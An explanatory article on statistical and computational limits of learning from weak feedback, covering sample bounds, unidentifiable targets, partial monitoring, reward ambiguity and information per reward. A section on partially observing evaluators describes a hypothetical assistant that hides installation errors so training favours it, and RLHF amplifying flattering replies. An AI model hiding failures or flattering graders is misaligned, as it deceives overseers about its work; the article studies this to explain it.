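# Statistical and computational limits on learning from weak feedback

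## What are the two ways in which feedback can be too weak?

A machine-learning system improves from feedback, such as a label on a photograph, a score for an essay, or a test that a program passes or fails. Weak feedback is any training signal poorer than a correct, complete label. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what machines can learn from data and the resources they need to do so, distinguishes two ways such a signal can fall short. It may carry too little information about the right answer, or it may contain the answer but require an infeasible amount of computation to extract it.

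Suppose a lock has an eight-digit code and answers each try with yes or no. There are 100,000,000 codes and a failed try rules out only one, so opening the lock could take 100,000,000 tries. If the lock instead reported whether each digit was correct, any one digit would take at most ten tries, and 80 tries would be enough to open it (or ten, if the user turned all eight wheels together). The number of codes is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the feedback. A supercomputer would not help with the yes/no lock, because a failed try gives it no information about the remaining codes to compute with.

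A password can also be hard to recover for the opposite reason, that the feedback is enough to identify it but finding it takes too much computation. Many websites store a password's cryptographic hash, a string of fixed length that a public formula computes from the password. Suppose that a site publishes the 256-bit hash of a password of 20 random characters from an alphabet of 64. There are 2^120 such passwords and 2^256 possible hashes, so the chance that any other password shares this hash is about 1 in 2^136. For practical purposes the hash determines the password, and anyone can test a guess in an instant. Yet NIST, the US standards institute, expects an approved hash function to make it computationally infeasible to find an input for a given hash value. At a trillion guesses a second, trying all the candidates would take about three million times the age of the universe. A computer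 with unlimited power would recover the password without further feedback.

### Learners, rewards and updates

A learner is any procedure that takes in examples or feedback and returns a rule. A label is the answer that comes with an example. The hypothesis class is the set of candidate rules among which the learner must find a good one, such as all eight-digit codes, or everything a neural network can compute under some setting of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the average error on the training examples would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Misiakiewicz (2025), in *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, points out that this process is not guaranteed to end at a good setting,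 let alone the best one.

In reinforcement learning, the learner isn't given the right answer but makes an attempt, receives a reward (a number for how good the attempt was) and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. A language model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible response. A typical policy gradient method samples several attempts at the same problem, compares each reward with the average, and changes the parameters to make above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable. If all the attempts receive the same reward, each reward equals the average and the update is zero.

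Learning therefore depends on the pass rate p, the probability that one attempt by the current model succeeds. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a formula that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses to connect repeated sampling with the theory of computation. With a pass rate of one in a thousand, a batch of 100 attempts contains a success only 9.5% of the time, and the other batches leave the model unchanged.

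*T1* (2026) describes this problem in training an agent to carry out tasks at a computer's command line. Many of the tasks were so hard that complete successes were too rare to be a useful signal, and a pass/fail reward gave zero even to attempts that met some of a task's requirements. The team switched to a reward that counts how many of a task's automatic checks the agent satisfies, which is like moving from the yes/no lock to the lock that reports on each digit. They could do this only because they had built their tasks with many separate checks. *T1* reports that another task collection, TMax-15k, has too few checks for this kind of reward.

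### How many examples are enough

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of feedback items needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence, ignoring computing time. For a finite hypothesis class there is a standard bound. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, prove it in a form that holds even when the learner sees only the final answer of a long calculation and none of the steps. The number of examples m that suffices is at most

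(2/ε) × (log|F| + log(1/δ)).

Here |F| is the number of rules in the class and log is the natural logarithm. The accuracy parameter ε is the share of new cases on which the learned rule may be wrong. The confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails because the training examples are unrepresentative. The learner only needs to return any rule in the class that agrees with every example.

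*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the short proof in full. A rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |F| bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |F| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives log(|F|/δ)/ε, the same bound without the factor 2.

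Suppose that the class consists of 2^1000 rules, one for each program of 1,000 bits, and that the learner should be 95% accurate with 99% confidence. Then log|F| is about 693, log(1/δ) is about 4.6, and 2/ε is 40, so the bound is about 27,900 examples (half that with the textbook's constant). Doubling the number of rules adds only about 28 examples. A larger class therefore requires very few extra examples, provided that the labels are correct, the examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases, and the class contains a correct rule.

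The bound is large for the yes/no lock, even though the logarithm of 100,000,000 is only 18. Any two candidate codes give different answers on just two of the 100,000,000 possible tries, and a rule that always answers "no" is 99.999999% accurate but never opens the lock. If the tries are random, identifying the right code requires an error below 2 in 100,000,000, and the factor 1/ε then raises the bound above two billion.

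### What "efficient" means

The bound doesn't address how the learner finds a rule that agrees with the examples. The obvious way is to try every rule, but for the 1,000-bit programs that means up to 2^1000 candidates. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this class to show that the search would need more steps than there are atoms in the visible universe, even though the examples would fit on a laptop.

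Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, that is, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. An exhaustive search over n-bit programs takes about 2^n steps instead. The difference decides what money can buy. A thousandfold increase in hardware lets an n³ algorithm handle problems ten times as large. The same purchase takes the exhaustive search from 100 bits to 110, and the next ten bits cost another factor of a thousand. (The definition is crude, since an n^20 algorithm counts as efficient and is hopeless in practice, but it draws the line in roughly the right place.)

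A learner can sometimes find a good rule in a huge class without a huge search. For example, there are about 5 × 10^47 rules of the form "bit 3 is one and bit 7 is zero" over 100 bits. The structure of this class lets the learner start with every possible condition and strike out each one that a positive example violates. The remaining conditions form a rule that agrees with all the examples, and the work is roughly the number of examples times the number of bits. Gradient descent gets much less useful information from some other simple-looking rules, such as parity (whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones).

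A fast algorithm often needs more data to find an answer than it takes to determine that answer, and theorists call the range between the two amounts a statistical-computational gap. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, illustrates it with a hidden group in a network. A coin flip decides whether each pair among n people is acquainted, then k of the people are secretly chosen and all made acquainted with one another. Groups of up to about 2 log₂ n mutual acquaintances arise by chance, so a planted group smaller than that can't be identified. An exhaustive search can find any larger group, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be of the order of √n. With a million people those thresholds are roughly 40 and 1,000, so an exhaustive search could find a group of 200, but nobody knows a fast way to do it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes a similar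 gap in sparse principal component analysis, the search for a direction of high variance that involves only a few of many variables.

Statistical limits are theorems that hold for every learner. Computational limits usually rest on an unproved assumption or cover only a restricted family of algorithms, so the strongest claim the evidence allows is that nobody knows an efficient method. Even the security of hashes is assumed, not proved. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that there is currently no way to prove a cryptographic protocol unbreakable, and that confidence in one comes from long use without a break.

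The gap also calls into question the usual definition of information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the amount of information in data depends on the observer's computing power. Their clearest example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string. By the classical measure, the string contains no more information than the seed, but no polynomial-time observer without the seed can distinguish it from coin flips.

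### Three cases

Lack of information comes in two forms with very different cures, so it helps to work with three cases.

The target may not be identifiable, meaning that two different targets produce exactly the same feedback. For example, a checker that reads only the last line of a mathematics exercise gives the same mark to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess. Distinguishing the two requires changing what the checker looks at, because neither more marks of this kind nor more computing will help.

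The feedback can also be too scarce even though the target is identifiable, as with the yes/no lock and the agent's pass/fail rewards. Enough tries would determine the target. The number needed depends on how much each reply reveals and, in reinforcement learning, on how often the starting model happens to succeed. More attempts or more detailed replies help in this case.

Finally, the feedback may contain enough information to determine the answer when there isn't enough computation to find it. The password hash is a purely computational example. More data of the same kind may not help at all, but a different kind, such as a hint about part of the password, can greatly shrink the search.

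Misiakiewicz divides the failures of learning a little differently, into failures of expressivity, sample size and runtime. Expressivity fails when the hypothesis class contains no good rule. He largely sets this failure aside because modern networks can represent so much, and it is in any case a defect of the learner rather than the feedback.

Most training signals in machine learning are weak in one of the following ways.

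| Kind of feedback | Example | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass/fail reward | A program fails its tests | Where the fault lies |
| Noisy label | An annotator ticks the wrong box on one scan in ten | Which scans those are |
| Biased label | A grader favours longer essays | Quality apart from length |
| Preference | A user picks one of two chatbot replies | Whether either reply is good |
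| Final answer without its working | "x = 7" at the end of an algebra problem | The steps that lead there |
| Weaker model's label | A small model marks a larger model's proofs | The right verdict wherever the small model errs |

Switching from one kind of feedback to another often trades one weakness for another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, compares human preferences with automatic checks of mathematics and code. Preferences are hard to learn from because the learner must estimate a hidden standard of quality from noisy choices. Automatic checks are much less noisy, but positive results can be so rare that the main difficulty is finding any.

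### Hard-to-verify tasks

A task is hard to verify if it has no reliable test of success that is easy to run. Such tasks matter because recent training methods rely heavily on tests. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei claims that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task good for training: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Recovering a password from its hash fully satisfies the first four but is still infeasible. It lacks the fifth, since a guess with one wrong character looks no better than a guess with every character wrong. Wei suggests averaging pass/fail results over many problems to get a graded score, but if every attempt fails, the average is zero. His law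 holds only because it is restricted to tasks that are "possible to solve", so it does not cover the computational limit.

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues at length that the label "hard to verify" covers tasks with little in common. Another LessWrong post, *benchmarking real work*, makes a useful distinction between tasks whose goal is unclear and tasks whose goal is clear but where it is hard to find out whether anyone has reached it. Tasks can also be divided into three cases by what their feedback lacks.

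The target can be unidentifiable in what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes these as tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far a set of experiments supports the conclusion that an AI system is safe. If reviewers approve both a sound assessment and a subtly mistaken one, more approvals will not distinguish the two, however many are collected. In most sciences, later experiments expose the mistake, which provides a new source of feedback. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments cannot count on this, because the mistake might come to light when a deployed system fails.

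Feedback is scarce when the question is whether a new diet improves health, an example from Wei. A large trial would answer it, but the trial takes years and produces a single result, so a learner that needs thousands of results will not get them.

Computation is the obstacle to checking a claim that a circuit with 200 input bits never gives a wrong output. The circuit diagram contains all the information needed, and testing any one input is quick. But there are 2^200 inputs, and every known method needs an exponential search for some circuits.

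## When does feedback leave the right answer undetermined?

If two different answers would produce the same feedback, no learner can reliably pick the right one. Most impossibility results about learning from people are versions of this short argument.

### The two-worlds argument

Suppose a company trains a language model to summarise medical records, using graders who read the summaries but never open the records. If the model's detailed summaries are accurate, the company should keep them. If the model is inventing the extra details, it should write short summaries instead. The graders like detail and give the same marks in both cases.

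A learner's output depends only on the feedback it receives, what it knew beforehand, and any random choices it makes. If all of these have the same probability distribution in both worlds, so does the output. A learner that ends up writing detailed summaries with probability 0.8 in world A therefore does the same in world B, so it is right 80% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B. In general, a learner that succeeds with probability s in one world succeeds with probability at most 1 − s in the other, so every learner fails at least half the time in at least one of them.

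The argument does not depend on computing power or the number of marks. It also covers learners that choose their own questions, as long as every question they can ask has the same distribution of answers in both worlds. It applies only if no single output is good enough in both worlds. It rules out a guarantee of success, but a learner can still guess correctly, and a company with independent reasons to believe that it is in world A may do very well.

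### Random and systematic error

Noise alone doesn't make a target unidentifiable. If 25 independent graders answer a yes/no question and each errs 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least 13 of them err, which happens about 1.7% of the time. Adding graders pushes the majority's error rate towards zero.

Now suppose that the graders make no random errors, but all give the same wrong answer to 10% of the questions. The majority is then wrong on those questions whether each has 25 labels or a million. A model trained on the labels could agree with the graders on every new question, for a measured accuracy of 100%, but be right only 90% of the time. The labels would be the same if the graders' answers were all correct.

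Errors that graders only partly share can be even worse. If each grader independently has a 60% chance of getting a trick question wrong, a majority vote of 25 graders is wrong about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, applies the two-worlds argument to people who compare pairs of actions. On a share α of situations the comparisons are biased. They favour the truly better action with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other, and the two worlds also disagree about which action is better. Gaikwad shows that after n questions any learner still falls short in one of the worlds by at least

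(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), with κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε),

where γ is the average cost of following the wrong world's best policy. Because this bound shrinks as n grows, he concludes that enough questions would resolve the bias, especially if an "oracle" flagged the affected situations.

In the paper's own construction, the bias seems to make the right answer impossible to learn, however many questions the learner asks. Take ε = 0.1. In one world, action A is better and the label names A 60% of the time. In the other, B is better but the label names B only 40% of the time, so it again names A 60% of the time. The learner sees the same thing in both worlds, and neither more questions nor the oracle can help. The lower bound is therefore true but much too weak, since it implies only that the learner needs more questions. The learner would also have to know whether the graders are more often right than wrong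 on the flagged situations. If it knew they were usually wrong, it could reverse their labels.

Disagreement between people creates another ambiguity. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the standard preference model assumes all annotators share one underlying preference. If 60% of people choose reply A over reply B, everyone may lean slightly towards A, or 60% may firmly want A while 40% firmly want B. Both cases produce the same data if each person chooses only once, but giving everyone A is much worse in the second case. Asking each person several times would distinguish the two cases, because people with a slight preference would vary their answers.

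Training can also amplify a bias. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward r into true acceptability q and a spurious feature s that graders happen to reward:

r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here α is the degree of alignment between the two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/λ) and rescales, where a smaller λ lets the model move further from its starting point. If two replies start out equally likely, one correct (q = 1, s = 0) and one merely flattering (q = 0, s = 1), then with α = 0.4 their rewards are 0.4 and 0.6. With λ = 0.1, training makes the flattering reply e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the correct one, and the share of correct replies falls from 50% to 12%. More preferences of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of r but would not determine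 how r divides into q and s.

Collecting feedback under different conditions can sometimes make it possible to separate the features relevant to the reward from the spurious ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that the relevant features are identifiable, up to an invertible relabelling, given data from several environments that differ only in the spurious features and some conditions on the learned representation. The theorem assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the spurious features once the relevant ones are fixed. It therefore helps when a learner confuses length with quality because long answers happened to be better, but not when the graders themselves reward length.

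Data from another source may also help. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study a strong model that learns from a weaker model's biased labels. In their setting, neither training on the weak labels nor asking the strong model to refine them converges to the right answer, however many labels there are. Weak labels combined with data from the strong model's original task do determine the answer, but only under strong assumptions about how the two tasks are related, and Somerstep and colleagues say their method for finding it is impractical.

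### When a learner never sees its own losses

A learner that acts repeatedly can influence what it observes, so whether its target is identifiable depends on the actions available to it. Partial monitoring is the standard model of this situation. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action while an opponent picks an outcome. A loss matrix gives the learner's loss for each pair of action and outcome, and a feedback matrix gives the symbol the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices in advance but never observes its loss.

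Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, give a simplified spam filter as an example.

| Filter's action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | What the filter learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Spam" | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| "Not spam" | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| "Don't know" | c | c | Whether the message was spam |

The usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. Without the "don't know" action, the filter behaves the same whether every message is spam or none is. If it marks a fraction f of messages as spam, its regret per message is 1 − f in the first case and f in the second, so over 1,000 messages its expected regret is at least 500 in at least one of the two cases.

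To find the best action, the learner must be able to estimate differences in loss between actions. Two actions are neighbours if a small change in the mix of outcomes can move the best choice from one to the other. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of neighbours, the learner can estimate the difference using feedback from some set of actions. It is locally observable if the learner can do this using only the two actions themselves and any others that are also best wherever those two tie for best. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) showed that these conditions determine how fast the best achievable worst-case regret grows. Its result for opponents who fix arbitrary outcomes in advance excluded some "degenerate" games, which Lattimore and Szepesvári later covered.

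| Class | Condition | Growth of regret | Size at a million rounds, ignoring constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | 1,000,000 |

The spam filter's game can fall into any of the four classes. Without "don't know", the game is hopeless. With it, the filter can count −1 whenever "don't know" reveals spam and +1 whenever it reveals a genuine message, which gives the loss of "spam" minus the loss of "not spam". If c is zero, the filter can always say "don't know" and the game is trivial. If c is above zero but at most 1/2, "don't know" is at least as good as either guess when the two kinds of message are equally common, so the filter can collect information with little extra loss and the game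 is easy. If c is above 1/2, guessing is always better, so the filter takes on extra loss each time it collects information and the game is hard. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) also distinguishes easy from hard games by how much the learner must lose to get information.

A hopeless game can have quite rich feedback. An example from Bartók and colleagues has six possible outcomes. For outcomes 1 to 6, in order, the losses are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for action 1, and 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for action 2. The learner can identify each of the first four outcomes but can't tell outcomes 5 and 6 apart.

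An example with two possible worlds, A and B, shows why this prevents learning. In both, outcome 1 occurs with probability 4/9. Otherwise, outcome 5 occurs in world A and outcome 6 in world B. The average cost in world A is 29/9 for action 1 and 34/9 for action 2, and in world B these costs are swapped. The learner sees the same symbols with the same frequencies in both worlds, so it cannot tell them apart. In at least one of them, it therefore does worse than the better action by an average of at least 5/18, or about 0.28, per round, however long it plays.

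These results suggest that a check can make learning possible even when its loss is high. A "don't know" action with 100 times the loss of a wrong guess still turns the spam game from a hopeless game into a hard one, where the average regret per round tends to zero. However, the theory assumes a finite game whose matrices the learner knows. Someone training a model on a hard-to-verify task often doesn't know which outcomes look alike, so they can't use the theorem to tell whether their game is hopeless.

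### What behaviour reveals about preferences

The goal of inverse reinforcement learning is to infer what people want from what they do. This is hard because people don't always choose the best means to their ends. If a father loses to his daughter at chess, he may have wanted to win but played badly, or he may have lost on purpose.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this ambiguity is general. It describes a person by a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, since a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed policy anyway. The proof assumes that the observer already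 knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation can't help. If nothing is assumed about the planner, then whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several fit the data, does not settle what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner p and the reward function R. If (p, R) explains a person's behaviour, so does (−p, −R). In the second pair, the person wants the opposite of R, but the planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. The second program is the first plus two minus signs, so it is almost as short. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest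 of all, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to follow this policy, or that every action they took was exactly what they wanted at that moment.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these absurd explanations are close to the shortest, given a "reasonable" programming language. They only conjecture that the absurd explanations are shorter than the sensible one, because human biases take so much detail to describe. Even without this conjecture, a preference for simplicity isn't enough to distinguish R from −R.

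The remedy is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, one might assume that a player who groans after a move has made a mistake. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

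Methods that learn from human comparisons usually assume that people are noisily rational. If two attempts have total rewards (or "returns") G₁ and G₂, a person is assumed to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With β = 1, a one-point advantage wins 73% of comparisons and a two-point advantage wins 88%. Each percentage corresponds to exactly one difference, so unlimited comparisons determine every return up to a constant that is the same for all attempts.

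The constant does not affect which policy is best, and one might object that most ambiguity about rewards is harmless for the same reason. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise test for whether ambiguity is harmless. A data source is good enough for a given use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result in that use.

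Potential shaping is a well-known way to change a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run, the amount added for entering each state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no behaviour can change. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most sources of data is harmless if the goal is to find an optimal policy for the environment where the data came from.

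Their results also show where the objection fails.

Noiseless comparisons can leave the right choice undetermined because they reveal the order of outcomes but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose that people always prefer the better outcome and rank X above Y above Z. The returns could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. An agent that must choose between a certain Y and an even gamble on X or Z should take Y in the first case and the gamble in the second. Noisy comparisons would reveal the size of the gaps, but only because the model specifies exactly how the noise depends on them. If people's errors follow another pattern, the comparisons may give wrong information about the gaps, or none.

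Expert demonstrations can leave the right action undetermined once the environment changes. Suppose that pressing a button succeeds half the time, and that the only alternative is worth 0.4. One reward function gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and another gives the reverse. Pressing the button is worth 0.5 on average under both, so an expert would press it in either case. If an engineer then fixes the button so that it always succeeds, the first reward function still favours pressing it, but the second favours the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove a very general version of this result for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Whatever values one chooses for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward function assigns those values and still fits the original behaviour perfectly. In the button example, asking people to compare a success with a failure would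 show which reward function is right.

Training also rarely finds the best policy. Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently, which matters if the algorithm stops at one of these other policies.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining data sources with different ambiguities always narrows the set of possible answers. They add that most sources are ambiguous in similar ways within one environment, so collecting data in several environments looks more promising than collecting several kinds of data in one.

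### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

All of this assumes that evaluators see everything they are judging. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their evaluator sees an incomplete record, forms a belief about what happened, and compares attempts by their expected returns under that belief. They prove that if the record is a fixed function of events, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours whichever policy looks best to the evaluator.

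One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. A successful installation is worth 6, a failed one is worth −4 because it damages the system, and doing nothing is worth 0. An attempt succeeds 30% of the time. When the evaluator finds an empty log, they think it 90% likely that the assistant did nothing and 10% likely that it hid a failure, so they estimate the value of an empty log at −0.4.

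| Policy | How good it looks | How good it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the system alone | −0.4 | 0 |
| Try, and show any errors | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 1.52 | −1.0 |

The best policy here is to do nothing, but training selects the one that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes the evaluator overestimate it by more than they would overestimate the best policy. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy performs worse in order to make a good impression, for example by cluttering its output with needless detail. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

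Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps, but it may not be enough to determine the right answer. In the example, the learner can tell from the feedback that an empty log is worth −0.4 to the evaluator. It may also know that an evaluator who sees an empty log believes there is a 90% chance that nothing was done and a 10% chance of a hidden failure. Values of 0 for doing nothing and −4 for a hidden failure fit this feedback, but so do values of −0.5 and +0.5, which would make hiding errors the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback from an evaluator with known beliefs determines the returns up to a constant and a set of combinations that they call the ambiguity. Sometimes there is no ambiguity, but sometimes it is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results.

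If we also assume that a failure is just as bad when it is hidden, the value of a hidden failure must be −4, and doing nothing must then be worth 0.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) generalises this step. It assumes that an evaluator values an attempt by adding up its features, such as "the installation failed", each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. The learner can recover the true value of every attempt if the evaluator's beliefs, across all the records they might see, are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The software example has three features (success, failure and an untouched system) and three kinds of record, which give three independent equations for the three unknown weights.

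In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could infer that people want the ball grasped, and stop rewarding the hand for hovering in front of it.

Nobody has an exact model of what an evaluator believes. Lang and Forré show that a looser model is enough if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows and passes the same test of variety. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. If the learner instead has to infer the evaluator's beliefs from the same feedback, the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described returns. Approval of a hidden failure is equally consistent with an evaluator who hates failures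 but was fooled and one who saw the failure and didn't mind.

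## How much information does one reward or noisy label carry?

When feedback determines the right answer, the number of pieces of feedback a learner needs depends on how much information each one carries, which information theory measures in bits. The answer to a yes/no question gives the learner one bit if it thought both answers were equally likely, so each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

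### Entropy

An outcome that had probability p carries −log₂(p) bits. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and learning which of 100,000,000 equally likely codes opens a lock carries 26.6. Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. For an event that either happens, with probability p, or doesn't, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

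The entropy of a binary reward or label that equals 1 with probability p reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 1/2 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is beforehand, so it is the most information that observing the outcome can provide on average.

The first try at the yes/no lock has an entropy of about 0.00000028 bits. At that rate, it would take about 95 million tries to collect 26.6 bits. The true average is about 50 million tries, because each failure rules out a code, which makes the next try slightly more informative.

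### A reward compared with a revealed answer

Suppose a model has a pass rate of p on some problem. If a teacher shows it the right answer, the model learns −log₂(p) bits, because that is how surprising the answer was. If the teacher only says whether the model's attempt was right, the model learns at most H(p) bits on average, where H is the binary entropy.

*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, gives a short proof that a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information about the answer. A training update depends on the attempt and the reward. The model wrote the attempt without knowing the answer, so any new information about the answer must come from the reward, which has only two possible values. The update may change billions of parameters, but multiplying a long list of numbers by one reward doesn't add information about the answer.

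| Pass rate | Bits from the answer | Bits from a pass/fail reward, at most | Rewards needed to match one answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.0015 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 870 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a model passes one attempt in a thousand, each success carries 10 bits, so successes contribute an average of 0.010 bits per attempt. Failures are almost fully expected, so they contribute only 0.0014 bits. Training the model on its own successes as if they were a teacher's answers doesn't avoid this limit. As *sft v rl* points out, a correct solution from an expert carries the full 10 bits, but a model that has to find one by sampling needs about a thousand attempts.

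The correct answer carries at least as much information on average as the reward, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the reward. The formulas can seem to show the opposite when the pass rate is above one half. At 90%, −log₂(p) is 0.15 bits and H(p) is 0.47, but −log₂(p) applies only if the answer is the one the model expected, whereas H(p) is an average over success and failure. If a model accurately assigns a probability of 90% to one answer and 1% to each of ten others, seeing the correct answer gives 0.80 bits on average, compared with 0.47 for learning whether the most likely answer is correct.

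If a problem has one right answer, right-or-wrong rewards for K attempts at it carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits in total, because either no attempt is right or all the right attempts gave the same answer. For 32 attempts, the limit is about 5 bits, compared with 32 bits for single attempts at 32 different problems. The actual amount is usually far smaller. If 1,000 answers are equally likely, 32 different guesses yield only 0.36 bits, and repeating a guess adds nothing.

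### Longer attempts

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model predicts each token of existing text and gets the correct answer after each prediction. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord and published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates how much information models get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he uses his figures for GPT-4's size and training data to calculate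 that its parameters could store about 3 bits per training token. The reward for a mathematical problem that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens to complete a task, the limit is a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining therefore provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as the reasoning problem, and about three million times as much as the agent's task.

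These figures are for a pass rate of one half, where the reward is most informative. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, the reward for the reasoning problem carries about a millionth of a bit per token, almost as little as the reward for the agent's task.

Pass rates may also stay low for most of training. Language models' error tends to fall as a power of the computing used to train them. If pass rates follow a similar pattern, each tenfold rise takes about as much computing as the one before. Rising from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 then takes four stages of about equal computing, and a reward carries at most 0.081 bits during the first three. This is a good reason to raise the pass rate by other means before reinforcement learning begins, and to choose tasks that the model solves about half the time.

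Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits. A model may not learn everything in its training text, and much of what it does learn, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little use. A graded reward could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. He guesses that, because of the shortage of information, models will improve on the tasks they practise and much less on everything else.

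### What random errors cost

Suppose each yes/no label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. Even for someone who knows the true answer, the errors leave H(η) bits of uncertainty about the label. A yes/no label has at most one bit of entropy, so it can carry at most 1 − H(η) bits of information about the true answer.

Flipped labels also increase the number of labels needed to compare two averages. Suppose that one method of solving problems succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the first method appears to succeed 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 45% = 51% of the time and the second still 50%, so the gap shrinks from five points to one. Random variation in an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so it takes about 25 times as many labels to detect a gap one-fifth as large. In general, flipping a fraction η of the labels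 multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η and the number of labels needed to detect it by about 1/(1 − 2η)².

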